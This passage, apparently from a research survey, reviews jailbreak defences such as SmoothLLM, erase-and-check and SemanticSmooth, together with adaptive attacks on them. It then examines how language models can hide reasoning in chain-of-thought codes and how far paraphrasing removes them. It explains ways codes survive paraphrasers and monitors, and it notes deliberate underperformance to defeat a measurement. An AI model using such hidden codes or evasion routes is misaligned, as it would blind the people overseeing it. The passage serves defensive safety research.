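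The paper gives the example of an organization that wants to stop suffix attacks 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve gives k = 6, meaning that six characters must change to bring the attack success rate down to 5%. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of the characters replaced, the paper recommends ten copies. By its formula, α is at least about 0.93, so even three copies would stop the attack about 99% of the time. The type of change matters more here than the number of copies. When the defence replaced one continuous patch, attack success levelled off at 4.3%, and by the fitted curve for that case, 28 characters would have to change to bring the rate down to 5%.

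The new certificate requires the defender to know a suffix's ε, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the average behaviour of many suffixes that an existing search produced. A suffix that withstands alteration unusually well could have a much higher ε. They acknowledge that PAIR's attacks would need a higher k, and they exclude attackers who adjust their suffix in response to the altered copies. Their experiments used only the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

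### Testing shortened prompts

Erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues, puts a safety filter in front of the model and needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit d. If it flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

If someone adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system must reject the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains. The defender can therefore measure the guarantee by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without building any attacks. Llama 2 caught 92% of them when used as the filter, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, caught 100%. When set to guard against suffixes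 of up to 20 tokens, the full procedure still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The perfect score may overstate how well DistilBERT would do on new requests. It was trained on 400 of the 520 requests in AdvBench and tested on the other 120. Robey and colleagues counted 24 requests in AdvBench that ask for instructions to build a bomb, so some test requests were probably near copies of training requests.

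Erase-and-check doesn't take a vote; it rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version of it. Kumar and colleagues show that this is better than a majority rule. If the attack adds 15 tokens and the procedure erases up to d = 20, the filter might flag only the five or six versions without any of the suffix, and a majority rule would let the prompt through. They prove that a majority rule can never certify suffixes longer than half of d. Rejecting on a single flag works because attackers gain from making harmful prompts look safe, but nobody gains from making safe prompts look harmful.

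The drawback is more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt 0.5% of the time, independently, checking 21 versions would reject about 10% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, so that it would not mistake a sentence fragment for a threat.

The number of checks also grows quickly if the attacker can put text anywhere. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, a suffix takes 21 checks, while one continuous block at an unknown position takes 611. Covering up to six tokens scattered through the same prompt takes about 4.6 million. With the short prompts in the experiments, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of suffix attacks aimed at the filter, but random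 checking provides no certificate.

### Voting over rewrites

Random typos damage the meaning of a prompt along with the attack. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the typos with seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarizing, paraphrasing and converting to a structured format. In SemanticSmooth, as the system is called, a small trained network selects the rewrites for each prompt, the main model answers every rewritten copy, and a judge counts the refusals. The table shows results for Vicuna 13B under attacks the researchers had prepared against the undefended model.

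| Defence | Suffix attack | PAIR | Random search | AlpacaEval | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 86.9% | 68.4% |
| One paraphrase | 22.7% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 72.2% | 34.8% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 15.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 76.0% | 49.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 2.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 1.3% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 62.8% | 28.6% |
| SemanticSmooth | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 84.4% | 67.4% |

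The second and third rows nearly isolate the effect of the vote, although the two defences used different models to paraphrase. Voting over several paraphrases stopped few attacks that a single paraphrase had missed, and PAIR did slightly better against the vote. The clearer gain was in ordinary accuracy, which rose from 34.8% to 49.6% on PIQA. A bad paraphrase of a harmless question matters less when the vote includes other paraphrases.

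Most of SemanticSmooth's advantage seems to come from choosing a suitable rewrite. When the system picked among the seven rewrites at random, PAIR succeeded 46.7% of the time and the AlpacaEval score fell to 68.2%. The network that normally picks the rewrite is in effect an attack detector. For attacks it tended to pick summarizing or reformatting, which can remove a fictional frame, and for harmless prompts it tended to pick spelling or tense corrections, which change little. In the 2024 preprint, its training examples included suffix and PAIR attacks, so its results on those two may be better than on an unfamiliar attack. Random search, which was not in that training set, succeeded more often than either.

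The results for erase-and-check look much worse here than in Kumar and colleagues' own tests. Ji and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to language models that flagged harmless prompts too readily. Kumar and colleagues had tested short questions that are easy to recognize as safe, such as one about the life of Marie Curie. The PIQA scores of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check are also far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means many responses must have been refusals or unusable.

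### Noise inside the model

A language model converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, as pixels can, so they allow something closer to the original form of smoothing. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the embeddings of the user's text in ten parallel copies. A vote across the copies picks each token of the answer. After 20 tokens the vote stops and the model continues from the original prompt, because an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

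The noise that worked best stretched or shrank each embedding without changing its direction, perhaps because the direction carries much of the meaning. The table gives results for Vicuna 13B at the stronger of the noise levels reported for both attacks. IFEval measures how often a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Defence | Suffix attack | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
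| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| Embedding noise | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Less noise kept the model more useful but stopped fewer attacks. At 40% of this noise level, the IFEval score was 44.4% and the PAIR attack succeeded half the time. Hase and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each attack, but a deployed system would need one setting for all of them.

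They do not offer a certificate, and they tested only attack prompts prepared in advance. The vote stops after 20 tokens, so an attack could evade it by making the model begin with a harmless introduction and comply later. The method also requires access to the embeddings, so a developer who uses someone else's model through a text interface can't add it.

### The cost of repeated queries

The four defences repeat different parts of the work.

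| Defence | Work for each prompt |
|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 10 answers and 10 judgements |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 21 filter checks and at most 1 answer |
| SemanticSmooth, N copies | N rewrites, N answers and N judgements |
| Embedding noise, 10 copies | 10 parallel runs for the first 20 tokens, then 1 |

For a 500-token answer, SmoothLLM with ten copies generates about 5,000 tokens. Embedding noise needs 680 token predictions, 200 during the vote and 480 afterwards, though the model must also process the prompt several times. Erase-and-check can need the least compute if the filter is small. SemanticSmooth needs the most compute for a given number of copies, since it rewrites each copy and Ji and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

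Users may notice little delay if the copies run at the same time. On one graphics processor, the average time for SmoothLLM on Vicuna rose from 3.7 seconds with two copies to only 4.2 seconds with ten. The total computation still grows with the number of copies, so a busy service would have to buy more hardware.

Robey and colleagues argue that most of the burden falls on the attacker, because finding one suffix takes about 256,000 queries and the defence needs at most about 20. But the attacker can reuse a suffix once it is found, and some suffixes work on many requests. The defender has to process extra copies of every message, and nearly all messages come from harmless users.

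### What the certificates cover

Each certificate is a conditional statement, and the condition does most of the work.

| Certificate | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing | The total change to the image is smaller than R | The label stays the same |
| SmoothLLM | The attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change | A known probability that one submission fails |
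| Kumarappan and Mehrotra's version | At least k changes leave the attack a success rate of at most ε | A minimum for the same probability |
| Erase-and-check | The attacker only adds tokens, up to the limit, and the filter flags the plain request | The system rejects the prompt |

The image and erase-and-check certificates cover every attack within set limits on what the attacker can do. The two SmoothLLM certificates depend on an assumption about how the model will respond to an attack. A defender can test that assumption on known suffixes but cannot verify it for undiscovered ones. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of six defences that act on the input, starts from the same problem. It distinguishes formal guarantees, whose conditions a defender can check, from empirical claims with unstated assumptions, and tests the defences with attacks built to fall outside those assumptions.

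None of the text certificates covers a reworded request. A request for the same harmful information as part of a story is not a plain request with a suffix added, so erasing parts of the prompt may never leave a request that the filter recognizes. There may also be no small number k of characters whose loss would break the attack. The erase-and-check certificate also excludes suffixes longer than the limit and requests that the filter misses in plain form. It covers only the filter's decision, not what the model writes in response to a prompt that passes.

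### Attacks designed for a random defence

A search for an adversarial suffix usually tries to minimize a loss L(x), which is lower the more likely the model is to begin a compliant answer to the prompt x. If the defence applies a random change T, the attacker can minimize the average loss over many draws:

(1/n) × [L(T₁(x)) + L(T₂(x)) + … + L(Tₙ(x))].

Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation in 2018 to break several image defences that relied on randomness. This technique searches for attacks that survive most of the random changes, even if they are not the strongest attacks on an undefended model. For example, suppose that one suffix always works in its original form but survives only 5% of random changes, while another works 70% of the time in its original form and survives 60% of random changes. An ordinary search would select the first, and a search that averages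 over the changes would select the second. In a majority vote over 11 randomly changed copies, the first almost never succeeds, but the second succeeds about 75% of the time, because voting increases a success rate that is already above half.

Robey and colleagues tried to attack SmoothLLM in this way. The usual suffix search uses gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the loss. SmoothLLM's random character changes cause the tokenizer to split the copies into different numbers of tokens, so the gradients had different sizes and the program couldn't average them. The researchers then built a substitute for SmoothLLM that randomly changed tokens instead of characters, and optimized suffixes against it. These suffixes did no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones.

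This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks. Mismatched gradients hinder one search method, and the substitute used a different kind of randomness from the real defence. Robey and colleagues prove that the suffix search can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because SmoothLLM has no gradient, but an attacker doesn't need gradients. Random search makes small changes to a prompt and keeps those that improve its score, and it could average that score over as many random copies as the attacker can run.

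PAIR also needs no gradients, since it works from the system's replies. Ji and colleagues ran adaptive tests with PAIR and with AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts by combining and altering them. They targeted Vicuna 13B with 50 harmful requests. In the table, "fixed" means they prepared the attack against the undefended model, and "adaptive" means they ran it against the defended one.

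| Defence | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, fixed | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| One paraphrase | 36% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| SmoothLLM | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 28% | 2% | 60% |
| SemanticSmooth | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

The first row shows that the fixed prompts were all known to work, whereas a new search sometimes failed even without a defence, so the comparison understates how much adapting helped the attacker. SmoothLLM's results barely changed, probably because attacks in ordinary language already survived the typos it introduces about half the time. Adapting helped most against erase-and-check and a single paraphrase. The rise from 2% to 60% does not contradict the erase-and-check certificate, which covers short suffixes added to a plain request, not AutoDAN's long, readable prompts.

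Voting helped in some of these tests. Adaptive PAIR succeeded 70% of the time against a single paraphrase and 34% against SemanticSmooth. But voting over paraphrases alone lowered the rate only to 64%, while voting over summaries lowered it to 38%, so most of the improvement came from the type of rewrite.

Later work leaves the same gap in testing. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, from May 2026, also argues that only attacks without gradients can adapt to a defence of this kind, and uses PAIR as its only adaptive test. PAIR's success rate ranged from 2% to 22% against the stronger version of that defence and from 4% to 40% against the weaker one. A search that averaged its score over the random draws would be a harder test and would match the way the defence works.

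## Can paraphrasing stop a model from hiding reasoning in its chain of thought?

The attacks in the last three sections come from outside the model, but a paraphraser can also rewrite a model's own chain of thought to remove encoded reasoning. Another model rewords the chain, and the first model has to continue from the new version. This should remove any code in the wording while preserving the argument.

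A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass. To do more, it has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, point out that if a model with L layers hid its intermediate results in T tokens of harmless-looking text, it could in principle reason for L × T steps without showing them to a reader.

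Training could push a model to hide its reasoning, because it rewards correct answers but may penalize some of the steps that lead to them. The small model that learned to replace banned strings with lookalikes is an early example. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues (2025) also found that when the banned strings belonged to one class, the model developed a code for the whole class and used it for strings it had not seen in training. It still solved the task the same way.

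Paraphrasing can also test whether a model's answer depends on the exact wording of its chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of 5! = 1x2x3x4x5, which a paraphraser changes to "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5". A model that relies only on the argument should still answer 120. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses paraphrasing to distinguish encoded reasoning from two other faults. If the model still answers correctly without its chain, the chain was unnecessary. If meaningless filler works as well as the chain, the model is reasoning internally. If paraphrasing alone makes the chain stop working, the original wording carried information that the paraphrase lost. Paraphrasing cannot fix the first two faults, because in neither does the answer depend on the wording.

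### A code made of opening sentences

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a model can learn to encode its reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's, and made the user's politics hard to work out. For example, a user might say they were born in 1960 and disliked the president elected when they were 20. The model has to work out that the year was 1980, recall that a conservative won, and conclude that the user is probably liberal.

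When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered directly in one step, it matched the user's views only 54% of the time. The researchers taught it to begin each answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a presidential election from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1980 was "In evaluating my standpoint, I will weigh up the available information." These sentences look like padding to a reader, but the model can recover the year from them. With them, its answers matched the user's views 80% of the time. Starting with a random sentence from the same list gave no improvement over answering directly, so the gain came from the code and not from the extra words.

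The training examples supplied the code, so the experiment shows that a 2023 model could use such a code, but not that it would have invented one. Even with these examples, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of the six runs.

### Three bits per kilobyte

To find out how much a paraphraser removes, Roger and Greenblatt needed stronger codes than the models of 2023 could learn. They built the codes themselves, using programs that could call language models as often as necessary, and tested them in four steps:

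1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder, which knows the code, tries to recover the bits.
4. GPT-4 judges the quality of the answer before and after the rewriting.

The last step is there because training would eliminate a code that made answers bad, and nobody would deploy a paraphraser that made them bad. The table lists the codes that relied on instructions to a language model.

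| Code | Where the message is | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | One of 16 opening sentences | 4 |
| Ages | The chatbot claims to be between 0 and 63 years old | 6 |
| Acronyms | A six-character string, used as a name or abbreviation | 30 |
| Free choice | The model devises its own code for each question | 30 |

Two further codes adapted watermarks, which slightly shift the probabilities of the tokens a model produces.

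If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly a fraction f of the time, the estimated capacity is

n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For the 4-bit introductions, a decoder that is right half the time receives about 1.05 bits per answer. A decoder that is right 1/16 of the time does no better than chance, so the formula gives zero. The formula counts every imperfect message as completely scrambled, so it somewhat underestimates how much information gets through.

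GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answers using two prompts. The first was an instruction to keep all the information in the answer. The second, for "context-aware" paraphrasing, included the question and an instruction to keep only what was relevant. With the age code, for example, a chatbot might claim to be 37. A faithful paraphraser should keep that claim because it is part of the answer's information, but one that knows the question was about exercise can leave it out.

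Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden message to less than 2 bits per answer. Since answers were around a kilobyte long, this gives the paper's main result of at most 3 bits per kilobyte, on average, for the codes tested. The result requires a context-aware paraphraser and an evaluator that penalizes answers that look abnormal.

The acronym code shows why the second condition is there. In one answer, the hidden message was NNOLMH, the name of the town where a story took place. The paraphraser rewrote the story but kept the name, as most people would. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect a 30-bit string like this 90% of the time. The message then gets through in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of answers, an average of 2.7 bits per answer. A version of the code that discarded suspicious-looking answers still got about 2 bits past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion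 and only a small loss of quality.

On maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo. On general instructions, paraphrasing lowered the score of the stronger models' answers by 8%. For maths, the judge rated how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right. This matters because a paraphrase can change the answer. In one of the paper's samples, the original answer multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20, but the paraphrase gave the correct product, 1/208. Both answers are wrong, since the question asked for the probability of drawing a king and then a heart, which is 1/52. But a monitor that read only the paraphrase would miss the model's multiplication mistake.

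The paraphraser also has to be weaker than the model whose text it rewrites, since a strong one might understand the encoding and preserve it. But a weak paraphraser may suspect that a large prime number used in cryptography carries a message and be unable to produce another, or it may not know whether two function calls in a program can be safely swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing the model that writes the text for unusual choices, so that it uses a prime from a common library or the first example on the relevant Wikipedia page. This would canonicalize content at its source when the paraphraser cannot do so.

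### What 60 bits could do

Three bits per kilobyte is very little, but modern chains of thought can be long. At that rate, a 20-kilobyte trace (more than 3,000 words) could carry 60 bits. Naming one of 18 elections takes about 4.2 bits, so the trace could hold about 14 results of the kind GPT-3.5 Turbo hid in its opening sentences.

Using those bits to reason would be harder than the total suggests. At this rate, each election year would take about 1.4 kilobytes of text. The rate is also a long-run average, so to send a particular result reliably, a model would have to spread it over the text with an error-correcting code. It would also have to encode and decode the result without writing down any of the steps. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that the limit makes encoded reasoning "mostly useless".

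Paraphrasing can stop a model from hiding reasoning only if it happens while the model is still reasoning. If the whole chain is written first, the model can read its own original words at every step, and the paraphrase affects only the final answer. Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose paraphrasing a long chain at several points, so that each new part builds on a paraphrased version of the earlier parts. In October 2023, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the price and 50% to the time, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was much cheaper but only twice as fast.

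The 3-bit figure also depends on the codes. They may be better than anything a model could run internally, in which case the figure is too high. Or an advanced model with long training might find irregularities in language that no human designer would think of, and the figure would be too low.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on codes that a model had learned, and got much less encouraging results. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write summaries of loan applications and to decide from a summary alone whether to accept the applicant. English applicants always got the loan and Welsh applicants never did. The summaries could not mention nationality, but the model learned to signal it. The applicants' finances predicted only about 70% of the decisions, so higher accuracy from the summaries meant that the model was using the signal.

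The researchers trained the model separately on six codes, two for each type of channel. The original, untrained model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per code with each of two prompts. The mild prompt, based on one Anthropic had used on mathematical reasoning, required the model to keep every detail and the original structure. The aggressive prompt listed places where a message might be hidden, from punctuation to synonyms, and required new wording and structure throughout. Before paraphrasing, the trained model decoded all six signals perfectly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, and how often a grader found that the aggressive paraphrase had damaged the content.

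| Code (English / Welsh) | Channel | Accuracy, mild | Accuracy, aggressive | Damaged, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / lower case | structural | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Numbered list / dashes | structural | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| "Employment" / "job" | wording | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Active / passive voice | wording | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Neutral summary / sceptical memo with invented concerns | meaning | 100% | 95% | 19% |
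| Education and work as a strength / a weakness | meaning | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The mild paraphraser left five of the six codes working and removed only the one that used the choice between active and passive voice. The aggressive paraphraser weakened all four structural and wording codes but had little effect on the other two. A signal carried by the content of the reasoning survives any rewriting that preserves the reasoning's meaning.

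The list code survived the mild paraphrase even though the prompt told the paraphraser to number its lists and never use bullet points. A few lines of code could have put every heading in the same case and every list in the same format without changing any facts. Fixed rules look safer and more thorough than a language model for removing messages hidden in a text's structure.

The 61% and 74% for the structural codes are hard to interpret, because they may reflect what is left of the signal or the decoder's use of the applicants' finances instead. Anwar and colleagues also planted these codes themselves and kept them simple. They note that codes that emerge on their own may be noisier and easier to break, and that mathematical reasoning has fewer places to hide a signal than a loan summary does. Their experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but it doesn't establish how often it would.

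### When a paraphraser reverses a code

The aggressive paraphraser did not fully remove the signal for "employment" and "job", even though the decoder was right only 38% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and reversing the decoder's answers would make them right 62% of the time.

The likely cause is the instruction to use different words. A paraphraser that has to avoid "employment" will often write "job", and may well do the reverse. In one published example, a summary used "employment" throughout, but its paraphrase included the phrase "their present job", which is the signal for a Welsh applicant.

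If a place in the text has only two possible words and the paraphraser always switches them, the code survives. The original decoder would get every bit wrong, but a decoder that knew about the switch could recover them all. In the example of the eight synonyms, a coin toss removed the message because the new word did not depend on the original word, whereas an instruction to change every word makes the new word depend on it.

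With equal numbers of English and Welsh applicants, 38% accuracy means that at least 1 − h(0.38) ≈ 0.04 bits per summary get through, where h is the coin entropy from the first section. This leak is small, but repetition would help a sender. If a long text repeated the same signal in 101 places, and the paraphraser treated each place independently, reversing each answer and taking a majority vote would give the right result about 99% of the time. A model trained with such a paraphraser in place could learn the reversed code as easily as the original.

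### Facts lost in rewriting

The aggressive paraphraser damaged 16% of the summaries overall, and between 12% and 24% depending on the code. The mild one damaged about 3%. The aggressive paraphraser changed one applicant's annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, which would be about $225,000 a year for a person who earned $28,400. In other summaries, 12 years in a post became "a decade and a half" and a full-time job became a permanent one.

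The grader, a model from the same family as the paraphraser, was probably too strict. In one example that it marked as damaged, the paraphrase seems to preserve every fact and only writes the sums of money out in words. A second test avoided this problem by measuring decisions. Anwar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on ordinary summaries with no code, then gave it 2,000 new summaries before and after paraphrasing.

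| Version of the summary | Correct decisions | Correct when the answer was "accept" | Correct when the answer was "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The overall loss was small, but the aggressive paraphrase made the model more lenient. It tended to replace exact figures for high expenses and negative cash flow, the main grounds for rejecting an applicant, with vague phrases. A monitor that reads paraphrased reasoning could also become more lenient if the paraphraser makes suspicious details vague.

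These errors also make paraphrasing a less reliable test for encoded reasoning. A model that performs equally well with a paraphrased chain may still be using a code that survived the paraphrase, and a model that performs worse may have lost only facts it needed. Tests on deployed models are ambiguous in the same way.

### The advantage of knowing the code

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that does not require a perfect paraphraser. They compare two readers of similar ability, a Receiver that knows the code and a Sentinel that does not. Each tries a task with and without the chain of thought. Let I_R be the improvement that the chain brings to the Receiver's score, and I_S the improvement it brings to the Sentinel's. The steganographic gap is

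I_R − I_S,

which is how much more the chain helps the reader who knows the code. Dividing by I_R gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_S/I_R. A value of 0 means that the chain helps both readers equally, and a value of 1 means that it helps only the Receiver.

In the loan experiment, the Receiver beat the Sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points on every code, including the two hidden in the meaning of the text, which paraphrasing had missed. The largest gap, for headings, was partly an artefact, because the Sentinel had never seen summaries in that style and accepted nearly everyone. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which narrowed the gap.

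A refusal can also inflate the gap, because the measure does not distinguish a Sentinel that refuses to read a message from one that can't read it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program, then asked other models to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor. With the most heavily trained version, the normalized gap was 0.20 for the standard GPT-4.1 and 1.00 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse mainly because it often returned an empty response when given enciphered text.

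The gap can also be zero when a code exists. Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model to write positive summaries for Welsh applicants and negative ones for English applicants, and in this case the Welsh always got the loan. A model without this training could predict the decision from the tone just as well, so by this definition the code was not hidden. The decisions were still biased, and a developer who looked only at the gap would not have noticed.

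After the aggressive paraphrase, the gap for "employment" and "job" fell from 28 points to −32. Anwar and colleagues take a negative gap as a sign that the paraphraser disrupted the code. But the gap is defined by the best use each reader could make of the text, and the measurement kept the original decoder. Reversing the decoder's answers would bring the gap to about −8, and retraining the decoder on paraphrased summaries might close it.

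### A paraphraser trained to decode

The gap can also serve as a training target for a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which the model is told whether a coin starts on heads or tails and whether each later flip lands on the same side or the other one, and has to name the final side. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A typical chain ran from Sun to Moon to West to East, so a monitor looking for the words "heads" and "tails" found neither.

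A second model of the same size learned through reinforcement learning to paraphrase these chains. Its reward was higher when its paraphrase helped the Receiver and the Sentinel equally, and lower if the Receiver failed a puzzle it had solved with the original chain. Without this penalty, the paraphraser could have closed the gap between the two by deleting everything. A control paraphraser had the penalty but no reward for closing the gap.

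| Version of the chain | Receiver's improvement | Sentinel's improvement | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 points | 4 points | 0.93 |
| Control paraphraser | 51 points | 5 points | 0.91 |
| Paraphraser trained on the gap | 51 points | 48 points | 0.06 |

The control left the code words in place, since nothing in its training encouraged it to replace them. The other paraphraser translated them back into "heads" and "tails". This made the hidden reasoning readable, which is more useful to a monitor than destroying it. The translation also canonicalized the chain by turning both "Sun" and "East" into "heads". This removed the choice between the two words, which could have carried a second message of one bit per flip.

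This was an easy case. The puzzles had at most eight flips, and the code had four words, which the researchers had listed in the Receiver's prompt. The paraphraser's prompt warned it to look for code words, and it only had to learn what those four meant. The results cover no other code. This kind of training requires a Receiver that uses the code and a task with known answers, so a developer must already suspect what the model is hiding. A model that knew about the measurement could also do badly on purpose, which would make the chain look useless to both readers.

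A Sentinel may not need a paraphraser for a code this simple. When the researchers made an untrained model reason for longer about chains that used only "Sun" and "Moon", it worked out their meaning more often and the gap narrowed.

### Paraphrasing during training

A developer could also use the paraphraser while the model is learning to reason, so that every chain of thought is paraphrased before the model answers. Julian Schulz (2025) describes what this might achieve in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz's would show that a model cannot cause one without its chain of thought, and that a monitor can read the chain.

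The paraphraser would help most against what Schulz calls linguistic drift. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model writing clear English, and a penalty on long chains, which are expensive to run, encourages it to invent shorthand. If the paraphraser can't follow the shorthand, it garbles the content and the model's answers get worse, so the model does better when it writes in language the paraphraser understands. The paraphraser could also scramble a code hidden in ordinary-looking text, as long as it changes the features that carry the message.

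The same pressure can favour codes that the paraphraser preserves, because training will reinforce any version of a hidden signal that gets through and helps the model reach correct answers. The mild paraphraser never disturbed the code based on heading format, for example, so a model trained with it could learn to use that code. Schulz notes that in one experiment, models trained to pass each other messages learned to get them past a paraphraser.

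One way to avoid this is to train without a paraphraser and add one only at deployment. If the model performs as well as before, that is some evidence that it does not rely on a code. If training without a paraphraser does lead to encoded reasoning, Schulz proposes training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that the second will remove a code that got past the first. For example, a model that hid its signals in headings while training with the mild paraphraser would lose most of them under the aggressive one.

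Nobody seems to have tested this proposal, and few of the training methods that Schulz reviews have been tested at all. The two paraphrasers would have to differ in what they preserve as well as in their wording. If both keep the order of the steps or the choice of examples, a code hidden there would survive the switch from one paraphraser to the other. The second paraphraser must also be accurate. The aggressive one in the loan experiment would have broken the code in the headings, but it also damaged the summaries, so a developer who saw performance fall could not tell whether the broken code or the damaged summaries had caused it.

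Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a more elaborate design that splits the model in two. One network, the "mind", reads the question and writes the chain of thought. A paraphraser produces several versions of it, and a second network, the "mask", reads the question and one of these versions and writes the answer. Training updates the mind and the mask but not the paraphraser. Because a separate network writes the answer, pressure to make answers look acceptable no longer acts directly on the network that does the reasoning. But the mind and the mask still learn together, so they could develop a shared code that survives paraphrasing. For designs with several models, Schulz suggests freezing some of them. A frozen model cannot learn a new code, so the others would have to write in language it already understands, but it also cannot get better at its part of the task.

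## Do current reasoning models rely on hidden reasoning that paraphrasing would remove?

Researchers planted most of the codes in the previous section, so those experiments don't show whether released models have developed codes of their own. Anthropic has looked for such codes in several Claude models by training copies of them on paraphrased reasoning. The copies did about as well at maths as copies trained on the original reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that those models did not need a code in their wording to solve maths problems, but much weaker evidence about other tasks and newer models.

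### The paraphrase-and-distil test

Distillation means training one model to imitate text that another model wrote. The test uses it in four steps:

1. Collect scratchpads that a reasoning model wrote while solving maths problems.
2. Have a second model paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrases. The base model is the version that existed before reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at length.
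4. Give both copies new problems, let each write its own scratchpad, and compare their accuracy.

If the reasoning model relied on a code that the paraphraser removed, only the first copy could learn it from the examples, so the second copy should get fewer answers right.

Fabien Roger ran this test in 2025 on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He took 10,000 scratchpads that led to correct answers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. The paraphraser put the text in a standard format and chose its words with some randomness, so it combined canonicalization with a randomizing transformation. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the copy trained on paraphrases was nearly as accurate as the copy trained on the originals. Smaller base models were much less accurate, but training on paraphrases instead of originals made little difference for them too.

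Roger also tried a "chunked" version, in which the paraphraser rewrote each scratchpad in several pieces and the style varied more from piece to piece. Accuracy was slightly lower. The two versions are not exactly comparable, because Roger removed whole-text paraphrases that were more than 25% longer or shorter than the original (about a tenth of them) but did not filter the chunked ones this way.

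Two other tests checked whether the content of the scratchpad mattered. A copy of the model trained to answer with an empty scratchpad did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Counting gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no reasoning to read back, so the benefit of a real scratchpad must come from what is written in it.

### How much could a code contribute?

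A paraphraser that destroys only part of a code will reveal only part of its effect. Let g be the gap in accuracy between the two copies, and s the share of the code that the paraphraser destroys. If the loss is proportional to the damage, the whole code contributes

g / s

points of accuracy. Roger compared the texts and judged that the paraphraser had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning, so the code could contribute at most five times the gap. This gave a limit of about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Roger added that a gap of 5 points in some future model would be very worrying, since the same calculation would then allow a code to account for 25 points, or half of the benefit.

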